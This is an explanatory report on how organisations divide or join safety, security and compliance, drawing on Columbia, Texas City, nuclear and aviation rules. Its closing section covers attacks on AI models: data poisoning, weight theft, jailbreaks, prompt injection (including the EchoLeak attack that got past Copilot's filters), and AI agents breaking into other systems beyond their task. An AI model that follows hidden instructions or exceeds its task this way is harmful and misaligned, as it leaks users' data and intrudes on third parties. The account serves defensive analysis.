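The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates safety and security at Britain's civil nuclear sites, commissioned and published *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023) by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The researchers first asked whether good corporate governance, meaning the way a board directs and controls a company, leads to good safety. None of the seven relevant papers they found answered the question, so they examined ten cases in which safety had failed.

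The ten cases included the 737 MAX crashes, Fukushima, the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, two explosions at BP operations, and poor maternity care at two English NHS trusts. The researchers chose major failures with enough published material, including independent investigations. They compared each case with the Wates Principles, a British governance code for large private companies, and recorded each failing under the principle that seemed to fit best. They found eight themes, including organisational silos, conflicts of interest, failure to learn, and boards that wanted only good news.

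The researchers used "silos" mainly to mean barriers that kept information from the right people, particularly the board. In many cases they couldn't tell whether the barriers were accidental or a convenient way for directors to avoid knowing. They also thought organisations probably need to separate functions to keep them manageable.

The other review is *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, which Taylor, Carhart and colleagues wrote for Engineering X, a programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. They examined twelve events between 1994 and 2006, including the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor, and sorted the investigators' findings under ten themes. Silos are not one of the themes. The closest is communication, which they considered a significant precursor in nine events and a contributory factor in the other three.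 This theme covers breakdowns between managers and workers, clients and contractors, one shift and the next, and operators and support staff.

None of the events in either review was a deliberate attack. The reviews therefore offer evidence about barriers to information in general, but hardly any about what happens when safety and security teams fail to work together. They also overlap, since Columbia and BP's Texas City refinery appear in both. The Health and Safety Executive's ten incidents involved only eight organisations, because BP and NASA each appear twice.

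### What a list of disasters leaves out

Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have had a disaster, and a reviewer finds that nine of those ten had divided functions. Whether this suggests that division contributes to disasters depends on how many of the other 990 are also divided.

| Divided organisations out of 1,000 | Disasters among the divided | Disasters among the joined | Effect of division |
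|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 in 500 (1.8%) | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | Nine times the risk |
| 900 | 9 in 900 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) | None |
| 990 | 9 in 990 (0.9%) | 1 in 10 (10%) | Much lower risk |

A reviewer who studies only the ten disasters would see the same thing in all three situations. Large organisations commonly divide these functions, so the first row may well be the least realistic.

The Health and Safety Executive's researchers recognised this problem, warning that organisations without a disaster may have the same faults, unnoticed because nobody scrutinises them as closely. They also felt that further cases would add no new themes. This gives some reassurance that the list of themes is complete, but studying an eleventh disaster would still not provide the missing comparison with organisations that had none.

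Taylor and colleagues chose events partly by how far the original investigators had identified organisational and cultural faults. This makes sense for people who want to learn about such faults, but it also makes finding them almost certain. Every theme appears in every event, except the management of contractors, which did not apply to five of them. A fault that all the failed companies shared could help predict failure only if safer companies had less of it.

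Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that someone tampered with an infusion pump will see its restarts as an obvious warning, but the same ward may have had fifty forgotten restarts caused by flat batteries. The Health and Safety Executive's researchers thought many of the signals that boards missed had been far from weak, though they conceded that this was easier to say afterwards. To judge a board fairly, they would have needed to count the similar signals that came to nothing.

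Investigators also decide which causes to look for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), many investigations stop at the broken part and the person closest to it. To avoid that mistake, the board made NASA's organisation a central part of its explanation and consulted experts in organisational theory. It had plenty of evidence for its findings, but investigators who look for organisational faults in a large organisation will usually find some.

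The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, described a similar selection of causes at the inquiry into the 1998 explosion at Longford, Australia. The parties emphasised different causes depending on whether they wanted to protect their own interests, prevent another accident or establish legal liability. Someone concerned with prevention will naturally favour causes that a company can change, and reorganising teams is easier than fixing a shortage of money.

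### A fairer test

A better study would choose organisations before anyone knew which would have an incident, record how each divided its functions, and follow them for years. It would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of divided organisations have a serious incident each year, and joining the functions halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 years of operation under each arrangement, or 470 divided organisations and 470 joined ones followed for ten years. They would also have to allow for differences in size, budget and the hazards each organisation handles.

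Researchers could more easily measure things that happen more often, such as how long a broken detector stays unrepaired or how many days a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. They could also compare companies that merge their functions with companies that don't, using the method of the study of American hospitals after data breaches. The Health and Safety Executive's researchers suggested working with companies that appear well governed and measuring their safety by more than a lack of accidents. They expected some boards to refuse, because taking part could damage their reputation or attract a regulator's attention.

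No such study of the division between safety, security and compliance appears to exist. The nearest work in the Health and Safety Executive's literature search was a 2013 review of hospital boards by Millar and colleagues, which found some evidence that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to give priority to patient safety and set measurable goals for it. But most of the studies reviewed looked at American hospitals at a single point in time, so they couldn't show whether the boards' attention to safety improved hospitals' performance or resulted from it.

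The claim that separation contributes to incidents therefore rests mainly on individual investigations. Investigators can trace a warning to the people who received it, as TEPCO did with the broken detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and this is good evidence that separation contributed to some incidents. Nobody knows how often it does, or whether joining the functions would prevent more incidents than it caused.

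### Why NASA's safety staff fell silent

The evidence is better on what happens when checkers depend on the people they check. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers assessing the damage had wanted pictures of the wing. Managers had decided before any analysis began that the foam strike was a maintenance problem, and they did not authorise the pictures.

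The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find safety staff involved at every level of these decisions, but it found that they had failed to speak up. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board concluded that this was not true in practice. It traced the safety staff's weakness through several attempts at reform.

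| Year | Attempted or proposed change | What remained or went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, Congress required NASA to set up separate safety and reliability offices | The offices' funding was tied to the programmes they oversaw |
| 1986 | After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission recommended a head of safety with direct authority, reporting to NASA's administrator | NASA created the post without that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on programmes and space centres for money |
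| 1990 | Congress's auditors called for central funding of safety | NASA did not adopt it |
| 1996 | NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor to simplify its contracts | NASA lost safety expertise and dropped tens of thousands of government inspection points |
| 2002 | A task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch | NASA still had no independent safety function that could halt a mission |

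In 1986 NASA gave safety a senior post and a place on the organisation chart, but not its own budget. A safety office funded by a programme has to ask that programme to pay for more inspectors, who may then delay its launches. The board found that by 2003 the shuttle programme was deciding for itself how much safety and engineering oversight it needed.

The board recommended an independent technical authority. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Pacheco Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, explains that this authority would be the sole owner of technical requirements, have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and independently check that the shuttle was ready to launch. Owning the requirements would give it more power than an adviser, because a programme manager can launch despite an adviser's objection but needs a waiver from the owner to depart from a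 requirement. Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, also called for an independent safety organisation with authority over all levels of safety oversight, but left the detailed design to NASA.

To support its recommendations, the board pointed to organisations with better records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its reactor programme kept technical authority away from managers responsible for costs and schedules. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company, independently verified that rockets were ready for US Air Force launches. The board reported that 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones, and credited the company's work with significantly reducing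 engineering errors.

The launch figures are the closest thing here to a test of independence, because they compare operations with and without an independent check. But Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets, and the board doesn't separate those effects. It also chose its model organizations for their good records, which creates a selection problem like that of disaster reviews, where cases are chosen for their failures. The direct evidence from inside NASA is more persuasive, because the agency was told in three reviews between 1990 and 2002 that its safety staff were not independent enough.

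The division between the checking functions does little to explain the problem. NASA typically treated safety, reliability and quality assurance as a single function from 1958 until the Challenger accident in 1986, but this did not make the staff independent of the programmes.

### Separating regulators from promoters

Governments have faced the same conflict of interest. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations while also regulating the stations' safety. A commissioner who imposed an expensive safety requirement made nuclear power harder to promote. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research, development and weapons work went to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

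Japan did something similar after the Fukushima accident. The regulator that had kept quiet about American safety measures belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power, so in September 2012 the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry.

The American and Japanese reforms separated nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but kept safety and security under the same regulator. The NRC regulates both, and so does Japan's new authority, which kept the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant shut because of security failures there.

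A formally independent regulator can still be lenient. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been independent for 26 years when it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running in the autumn of 2001, partly because the operator had misled it. Moving regulators out of an agency that also promotes the industry removes one reason for leniency, but they still depend on operators for much of their information.

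### The line to the top at Texas City

Companies can change whom their safety staff answer to, even though they can't move them to another government agency. On 23 March 2005, a distillation column at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed. The escaping hydrocarbons ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. *Texas City refinery explosion*, an opinion piece by the forensic engineer Sean Brady based on an investigation report, describes how the reporting lines kept knowledge of the danger from people who could have acted.

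The refinery's process safety manager, who worked to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, had helped write an article about weaknesses in BP's approach after an incident at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. But the manager reported to the head of health, safety and environment, who knew little about process safety. The only safety measure in the head's incentive scheme was personal safety, which concerns injuries such as those from falls. The process safety manager had no direct line to the refinery's leader or to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment. The vice president's staff wrote standards but did not check that refineries met them.

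Savitha Balu's thesis examines Hopkins's argument that this decentralised structure contributed to BP's blindness to major risks. According to Brady, Hopkins believes that what a company centralises shows what matters to it. McDonald's, for example, centralises quality control so that customers get the same meal everywhere, while BP's head office closely monitored cost-cutting but left process safety to each site. Hopkins wanted safety specialists to report to more senior specialists outside the site, in a line that ran to the top of the company.

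Pacheco Monteiro and colleagues explain why a formal reporting line may not be enough to make a safety manager independent. Many companies give a site's safety manager two bosses, the site leader and the corporate head of safety. The boss who chooses the manager, sets the goals and assesses performance usually has more influence. If that is the site leader, the corporate safety staff become advisers whom the site can ignore. A safety manager who answers mainly to the corporate head can oppose the site leader without worrying about the next appraisal.

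The same researchers studied an oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017 by observing meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. They describe three situations in which they think decentralisation harmed safety. But they chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and they did not compare it with a centralised company. They also accept that decentralised companies can operate safely.

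Counting publications overstates how varied the evidence from Texas City is. Hopkins advised the US Chemical Safety Board during its investigation, according to the Australian National University's *Emeritus Professor Andrew Hopkins*, so his analysis and the board's are not independent.

Balu's thesis examines Hopkins's claim that managers with commercial priorities can discount safety-critical information as it passes up the hierarchy, and his proposal for independent, centralised reporting lines for specialists. Such lines will help if those managers filter out bad news, but if senior executives receive the news and don't understand it, a more direct line will only bring it to them sooner.

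Central control can also exist without independence. NASA's shuttle programme was highly centralised, yet its managers stifled analysis by the engineers studying the foam strike. Reporting directly to the top helps only if the person there will put safety ahead of the launch date. Centralisation can also overload senior managers and slow their decisions. A hospital can reduce the delay by letting any nurse take a suspect pump out of use but requiring a specialist's permission to put it back.

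### Reasons to keep the checking functions apart

Confidentiality is one argument for keeping safety, security and compliance separate. Security staff sometimes investigate colleagues, including safety staff, and can't share every suspicion with the people they are investigating. Safety staff also need to keep confidences. Taylor and colleagues recommend that organisations respect anonymity when people report errors. A nurse who typed 50 instead of 5 may tell a safety officer who promises not to punish honest mistakes, but may hesitate to tell a department that also investigates sabotage or reports breaches to a regulator.

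Another reason to keep the functions apart is that specialists in a combined department may report to someone who knows less about their field. Texas City's process safety manager worked in a combined health, safety and environment department whose head knew more about a different kind of safety. The head of a merged safety and security department would probably also come from one profession, and might give most attention to the measures that profession understands. Separate departments protect specialists from this, but so would letting the process safety manager take a concern directly to the refinery's leader.

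A single chief might also trade one risk against another without anyone else noticing. If the clinical safety officer and the security chief report separately, the director hears that one wants the login screen on the infusion pump removed and the other wants it kept. A single chief could decide that fewer intrusions are worth a few delayed doses and send the director one recommendation, and the director might never learn that the specialists disagreed.

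The US Navy's reactor programme handles this by requiring leaders to hear minority opinions. When nobody offers one, managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves. A merged hospital department could attach any overruled specialist's objection to its recommendations, which would keep the disagreement visible without separate departments.

The strongest support for two separate checkers comes from SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarine flooding, which it started after losing USS Thresher in 1963. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the approval of two organisations. One has final authority over technical requirements, and the other verifies compliance. Because both examine the same request, each has a chance to catch the other's mistake. The hospital's three offices, however, examine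 different parts of the pump, so they cannot catch each other's mistakes.

The reforms that followed the Columbia, Texas City and nuclear failures mostly sought to make oversight independent of people with something to deliver or promote. They give little reason to keep safety and security specialists from seeing each other's findings. But merging departments doesn't guarantee independence, as the 737 MAX showed. A hospital could let its safety officer and security chief share data and review the pump together, as long as neither reports to the director who has promised the pump by April.

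## How high-hazard industries have joined the functions without merging them

Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare have tried to make safety and security specialists work together without putting them in one department. The specialists may still disagree. For example, a clinical safety officer and a security chief who review an infusion pump together may disagree about its login screen. The regulators' rules differ in who has to settle a disagreement, and none comes with good evidence that it has reduced incidents.

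### One line of management at nuclear power stations

INSAG-24, the 2010 report in which an IAEA advisory group described barriers that could hold up firefighters, recommends putting ultimate responsibility for safety and security at each power station in a single management structure. Safety and security specialists keep their separate jobs, but before anyone changes the plant's design, layout or procedures, both must consider whether the change would harm safety or security.

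Safety and security staff each need something the other knows. Security staff depend on safety specialists to tell them which failures could release radioactive material, so that they can decide which equipment to guard most closely. But a detailed study of how a reactor might fail could also show a saboteur where to start, so the group wants managers to restrict such studies, even though safety staff normally share what they learn.

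The group's rule for settling conflicts is to choose the option with the lowest overall risk to the public, but the group accepts that probabilistic methods are hard to apply to security. A manager may therefore have to compare a calculated chance of an accident with an expert's opinion about attackers, and two competent managers could reach different answers.

An attack leaves little time for discussion, so the group wants a single chain of command for emergency decisions. Police or soldiers who respond should normally consult the operator before acting on the site, because they may not know what damage to avoid. The operator should identify in advance the situations where this won't be possible and write procedures for them. WENRA, the association of European nuclear regulators, adds that staff should assume neither an accident nor an attack until someone confirms the cause. On a hospital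 ward, that would mean taking a malfunctioning pump out of use and keeping it for examination, whichever office turns out to be responsible.

Putting one manager in charge of both safety and security creates a risk, because that manager is also responsible for producing electricity. NASA's safety staff fell silent when they depended on the programmes they checked. In its guidance, WENRA offers some protection against this by asking operators to have independent oversight of safety and security, with a clear mandate from top management and a process for resolving conflicts between the two.

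INSAG-24 gives no figures on whether plants organised in this way have fewer incidents. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant shows that putting one person in charge of a site isn't enough. TEPCO's security staff there heard warnings at meetings with the regulator but did not report them to the site superintendent as important.

### The American rule on changes

The United States had already made one part of this advice compulsory. 10 CFR 73.58, which the NRC issued in 2009, requires the operator of a nuclear power station to assess whether a change could harm safety, security or the site's emergency plan before making it. The rule covers physical alterations, maintenance, new procedures, access restrictions and changes to guards' assignments. An operator that finds a conflict must tell the appropriate staff and take measures to compensate for it.

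A hospital with a similar rule could not add a login screen to its pumps until someone had assessed how much it would delay nurses. The rule would not determine whether the hospital should add the screen. In the American version, the operator keeps that decision and chooses which manager makes it.

Staff also have to recognise when a change needs an assessment. In 2008, an engineer at the Hatch plant installed a software update on a business computer without knowing that it would reach the control system, and the update shut down a reactor. This happened a year before the NRC issued the rule, so it doesn't show that the rule fails. But an engineer in the same position today might still see no reason to ask for an assessment.

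Comparing incident figures from before and after 2009 would be a poor way to measure the rule's effect, because the NRC introduced the rule together with several other security requirements, including one on cybersecurity. A record of the conflicts that operators found during these assessments, and how they dealt with them, would be more useful.

### One regulator or two

If a power station has separate safety and security regulators, one could order it to build a barrier across a route that the other has ordered it to keep clear. According to INSAG-24, many countries see advantages in having a single regulator for both. Where there are two, INSAG-24 calls it essential that they consult each other so that their requirements are compatible.

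*A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a joint 2023 publication by the IAEA's advisory groups on safety and on security, lists Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries with one regulator for both functions, and Australia and France among those with two. In security principles cited by WENRA, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks operators to identify conflicts between safety and security and deal with them promptly.

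Even a single regulator can't include everyone involved. It needs intelligence about possible attackers, and it may need the police or the army to fight them. The 2023 advisers thought it unrealistic to include such forces in a regulatory body. Safety work doesn't depend in the same way on secret information from the state, so some division would remain after any merger of regulators.

A single regulator also doesn't guarantee that operators coordinate safety and security. The NRC already regulated both when a computer worm reached the safety display at Davis-Besse through a network connection that the plant's engineers may not have known about.

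The 2023 report goes further than INSAG-24 on culture, the attitudes and habits staff bring to their work. The advisers believe a separate security culture was useful while security was becoming a priority. They now want a closely coordinated culture and do not rule out a joint one in the long term. They recommend that safety and security experts train each other, and that the IAEA replace its separate glossaries with one.

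The IAEA has found this difficult itself. According to the advisers, five committees and a commission support its safety standards, while one committee supports its security guidance. In 2009 a joint task force outlined a long-term plan to merge the two series of publications, but the agency had not carried it out by 2023. The advisers think a common process would probably be more effective and use fewer resources, though they offer no measurements. They also doubt that the two fields' basic principles would be simple to merge, because a country's security arrangements need elements that have no counterpart in safety, such as criminal penalties.

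Governments don't agree on a model either. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021) summarises a 2018 meeting of more than 120 people from 64 countries. The participants said that their views were not a consensus and that some countries intended to keep their existing arrangements. Comparing the incident records of countries with one regulator and countries with two would not show which model works better, since the countries also differ in their reactors, laws and the threats they face.

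### European aviation's rules on information security

European aviation has added an information security management system and linked it to the safety management system that airlines already had to run. European Union rules called Part-IS now require airlines to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. The rules have applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026.

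The rules cover computer problems that could affect safety. Copying an airline's customer list breaks other laws but may not affect a flight, while altering the software that calculates take-off speeds could cause a crash. A security specialist can work out how an intruder might get into that software, but needs a pilot or a safety specialist to explain what a speed ten knots too low would do. They have to talk to each other before anyone can rate the risk.

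Part-IS also makes the accountable manager, who answers to the aviation authority for the whole organisation, responsible for information security. Companies in a group may share one person to run information security, but that person and the accountable manager must then coordinate their work. Ireland's health service had no senior executive or manager with comparable responsibility for cybersecurity when it suffered a ransomware attack in 2021.

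Organisations have 72 hours to report an incident or weakness that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. A safety regulator therefore receives the security warning and can decide whether other companies need to know. The accountable manager settles internal disputes but also has to keep aircraft flying, so a security specialist may still lose an argument about grounding them.

Passenger screening and other protection against hijackers come under separate European security rules, so a new cockpit door would not automatically receive the same joint assessment as new cockpit software.

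It is too early to judge the effect. By early October 2026 airlines had worked under Part-IS for less than eight months, and airline accidents are so rare that even several years of figures may not reveal it. Regulators could learn sooner from the reports, for example by checking how often safety staff changed a security team's view of how serious a weakness was.

### Medical devices and hospital software

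American law puts the duty to join safety and security mainly on the manufacturer. Since 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers to give the FDA cybersecurity evidence. The infusion pump's manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the pump goes on sale. It must also provide updates, as soon as possible for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks.

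The FDA judges the pump's safety and its cybersecurity in the same application, and can keep it off the market if either is inadequate. If the manufacturer's engineers disagree about a login screen, they know that the same agency will consider both the risk that the screen delays a dose and the risk that someone alters a dose without it. But section 524B gives duties to the manufacturer, not the hospital, and doesn't specify who on the ward should decide whether to interrupt treatment to install an update.

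The law will probably affect incidents slowly, because it applies when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device, and hospitals keep pumps for years. Better hospital networks could also reduce attacks on pumps, which would make the law's effect hard to measure.

England's standards require a hospital to have a clinical safety officer and to repeat its clinical risk management when it modifies a system. A login screen added after the pumps arrive should therefore go to the officer, who can object that it will slow nurses down in an emergency. If the officer and the security chief can't agree, the hospital's managers have to decide.

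The standards were eight years old when WannaCry disrupted English hospitals in 2017, yet NHS Digital found that trusts had generally not identified cybersecurity as a risk to patients. This suggests that appointing someone to look for harm to patients is not enough if that person doesn't consider that an unpatched computer could cause it. It doesn't prove that clinical safety officers have no effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

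### Analysing accidents and attacks together

Specialists who meet to discuss a change still need a method that covers both accidental and deliberate causes. Ylönen and colleagues explain why the usual methods don't. In a hazard and operability study, common in the chemical industry, a team works through a plant and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or reversed. Such studies focus on random failures and human error, and usually disregard simultaneous failures, which an attacker can cause on purpose.

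According to Ylönen and colleagues, security teams often take the worst outcome from the safety study and assume an attack would cause it. But an attack may be unable to cause some of the outcomes in the study, and may cause others that the study didn't consider.

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from Leveson's method for analysing accidents. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, and then on the hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to those losses. Next they draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, what carries them out, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They look for causes,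 both accidental and deliberate, only after completing these steps.

For a locked cockpit door, the loss is the death of people on board. One hazard is that an attacker reaches the controls, and another is that nobody fit to fly can reach them. In the diagram for the A320 door described earlier, commands come from the pilot's switch and the keypad outside, and information comes back through the camera and buzzer. The table covers some of the commands.

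| Command | When it is unsafe | Possible accidental cause | Possible deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot unlocks the door | An attacker is outside | The pilot mistakes the attacker for a colleague on the camera screen | The attacker forces a flight attendant to ask for entry |
| Nobody unlocks the door | The pilot inside is unconscious and a colleague is outside | The colleague forgets the emergency code | Someone has damaged the keypad |
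| The pilot locks the door | The pilot outside needs to take control | The pilot inside moves the switch by mistake and then passes out | The pilot inside intends to crash the aircraft |
| The lock lapses after five minutes | An attacker who has the emergency code is still outside | The pilot is busy and forgets to renew it | An accomplice distracts the pilot |

A pilot who intends to crash the aircraft, as on Germanwings flight 9525, appears in this table even if the analysts did not start by listing pilots as a threat. They ask when locking the cockpit door would be unsafe, find that it is whenever the pilot outside needs to get in, and then ask why the pilot inside might lock it. Safety staff can suggest a slip or an illness, and security staff can add intent.

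Even with the method, someone with authority still has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other, or find a measure outside the door's design, such as keeping a second person in the cockpit.

Such a table is also easy to fill in after the crash. If the officials and pilots who specified stronger doors after 2001 had used the same method, they might have written only "switch failure" in the row about locking. A fair test would give the design of a real system to several teams that didn't know how it had failed, have some use STPA-Sec and others their usual methods, and compare what they found. Even a good result would show only that the method finds more hazards, not that its users have fewer incidents.

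Ylönen and colleagues describe another method, PHAROS, which came out of their own project. It works backwards from the release of a dangerous substance. Process, control and security specialists ask what physical event could cause the release, such as too much pressure in a vessel. They then work out which valves or pumps would have to be in the wrong state, and which control-system commands would put them there. They also check the existing safeguards. A relief valve opens under pressure without waiting for a command, but an automatic shutdown depends on software that an attacker may also control. When the researchers published in 2022, nobody had yet tested PHAROS in practice.

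### What chemical plants have joined in practice

The same researchers used their 23 interviews to study how far European chemical plants had brought safety and security together. Eleven were with people from the chemical industry and its plants, 7 with regulators, 3 with industry associations and 2 with a security company. The plant specialists were in Finland and Italy and the regulators in Finland and the Netherlands, so the evidence on Dutch plants comes from people outside them. The researchers also reviewed 31 articles published between 2009 and 2019.

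They looked for integration in an organisation's structure, procedures and culture. Besides the joint units described earlier, which often left out cybersecurity, companies combined some procedures by recording safety and security incidents in one system and holding emergency exercises that covered both. IT experts took part in some discussions of process safety. Neighbouring plants in industrial parks shared guards and fire brigades, and inspectors from different fields sometimes visited together.

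Joint risk analysis was much less common. The researchers could not judge from the interviews whether plants had a shared culture. They concluded that integration was still in its infancy, but they also considered separate specialist work on safety audits and on methods for finding security weaknesses essential.

Plants had therefore joined more of their work on responding to incidents than on anticipating them. Cost may explain some of this. Two neighbouring companies that share a fire brigade save money at once, whereas a joint analysis takes several specialists' time and may lead to expensive changes. This is an inference, because the researchers did not ask interviewees directly about their motives.

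The law puts little pressure on companies to manage safety and security together. *Integrated management of safety and security synergies in Seveso plants* (Ylönen, Nissilä and colleagues, 2021) explains that the European directive on major chemical accidents covers more than 12,000 sites but does not require a security analysis. It does require operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, which a company could read as including attacks. The project also surveyed companies about their awareness of threats to computers and equipment, but so few replied that the paper treats the results as only indicative.

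Ylönen and colleagues cite a review of 369 security incidents in the process industry, in which about 27% of those from the previous 20 years had causes related to computers. Another review found 82 computer-related incidents over 50 years in the chemical industry and similar sectors. Neither figure shows whether joining the functions helps, because the researchers did not compare incident rates at more and less integrated plants. Researchers could start with plants that record safety and security incidents in one system. Those records could show whether safety staff learn of a security fault sooner than at plants with two systems, and whether anyone repairs it sooner as a result.

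## Why an attack on a model crosses all three remits

A chemical plant that records safety and security incidents in one system still has to label each one an accident or an attack. Investigators can usually find out which of the two damaged a valve, but an incident involving an AI model can be both.

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to write and answer questions by training on huge collections of text. Training sets billions of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how a model responds. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or access to someone's files, that carries out a task over many steps.

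A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can act on it. The infusion pump's is fairly easy to list, and includes its keypad, its network connection and the server that sends its dose limits. A language model is harder to protect, because its instructions and the material it works on both reach it as text. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that nobody can screen ordinary language as strictly as structured input, such as a form field that accepts only digits. Anyone who can add text to a model's input can therefore try to give it instructions.

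### Five ways a model figures in an attack

An attacker can tamper with a model before anyone uses it. *Data poisoning* means planting examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only on a subject the attacker has chosen. The developer's staff may notice the odd behaviour and blame ordinary errors in the data.

A thief can copy a model's weights, which now represent billions of dollars of research and development, according to an estimate in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by specialists from the RAND research institute, the security company Irregular and elsewhere (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The original model keeps working as before, so staff who monitor its behaviour notice nothing. But the thief can run the copy without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals.

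Customers can be attackers too. A customer can use a *jailbreak*, which is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Any harm from the answer usually falls on someone other than the customer.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker needs no account with the developer, and the user may be the victim.

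An AI agent can also break into a system without an outside attacker, because doing so helps with its task, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The developer would see this as *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, while the owner of the other system would see it as a break-in.

The table lists what each function would probably see. The last column is a judgement about who usually takes the first call, not a count of real cases.

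| What happens | Safety function sees | Security function sees | Compliance function sees | Usually called first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the training data | Bad answers on some subject, with no obvious cause | Tampering with a data source, perhaps months earlier and outside the company | Test records that may describe the model wrongly | Safety |
| Someone steals the weights | Nothing, because the model behaves as before | The theft of a valuable file | The loss of a trade secret, and perhaps a duty to report it | Security |
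| A user gets past the refusals | A harmful answer | A failed safeguard, though the user had permission to use the model | A customer who broke the terms of use | Safety |
| Someone hides instructions in an email | An assistant that did something its user never asked for | An outsider who got data out through the assistant's own access | A possible leak of personal data | Security |
| An agent breaks into another system | An agent that went beyond its task | At the developer, traffic from its own agent; at the victim, an intruder | Possible unauthorised access to someone else's computers | The victim's security staff |

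The team that responds first may lack knowledge that another team has. Safety staff who don't suspect poisoning might retrain the model on the same poisoned data. Security staff can work out how a thief reached the weights, but they need safety staff to judge what someone could do with a copy that no longer refuses any request.

### An adversary and a fault at once

Under the usual division by intent, security staff ask whether there was an adversary, and safety staff ask whether there was a fault. With prompt injection, the answer to both is yes. An adversary wrote the instructions in the email, and the model followed them because of a fault in its behaviour, a readiness to follow instructions in whatever it reads. Each team could therefore reasonably claim the incident or leave it to the other. When a developer's agent breaks into another company, the developer's safety staff find a fault,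 but its security staff may find no outside adversary and close the case, even though the other company has had an intruder.

As with the infusion pump, a low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that if a failure happens by accident once in a million times, an attacker may be able to cause it every time. Suppose an assistant mistakes ordinary text for an instruction once in a million emails. A company that receives 10,000 emails a day would see this about once every 100 days, usually with no harm done, and a safety officer might accept that. But an attacker who finds the wording that causes the mistake can send it to every employee in one afternoon.

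The two kinds of testing can therefore give opposite results for the same model. Qi and colleagues point out that training a model to avoid harmful answers reduces accidental harm, even though attackers can get around it. A safety team can truthfully report an improvement while a security team reports that the same safeguard doesn't work.

### One email and three functions

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI assistant to summarise what customers have said about a late delivery. The assistant searches her mailbox and files, where an email from an outsider contains hidden instructions. It gives the manager a sensible summary, but it also follows the instructions and sends customers' names and addresses to the outsider.

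The company's security staff would normally look for a stolen password, a malicious program or a login from an unusual place. They would find none of these, because the assistant used the manager's own access to her files. They might notice data going to an unfamiliar address if they monitor what the assistant sends. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a related attack that would be even harder to find. The attack makes a summary misleading without running code or breaking into anything, and the summary can still look reliable.

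Safety staff would see that the assistant had done something the manager never asked for. They could test it on thousands of ordinary emails without reproducing the behaviour, because none would contain the attacker's wording. Even if they found the cause, retraining the model could take a long time, and somebody would have to decide whether employees could keep using the assistant in the meantime.

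The compliance staff need to know whose data left the company and when, because privacy law may require the company to notify a regulator and the customers. But they can't begin until someone tells them there has been a leak. If the safety staff have recorded a strange answer and the security staff an unfamiliar web address, there may be no mention of personal data in either record.

### EchoLeak

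In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security found that a very similar attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. Copilot can read the emails and files that its user can open. An outsider could make it send out confidential information by sending an employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything, because Copilot only had to come across the email while answering a later question. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack got past a filter designed to detect such instructions and two controls on links and outside content in Copilot's answers.

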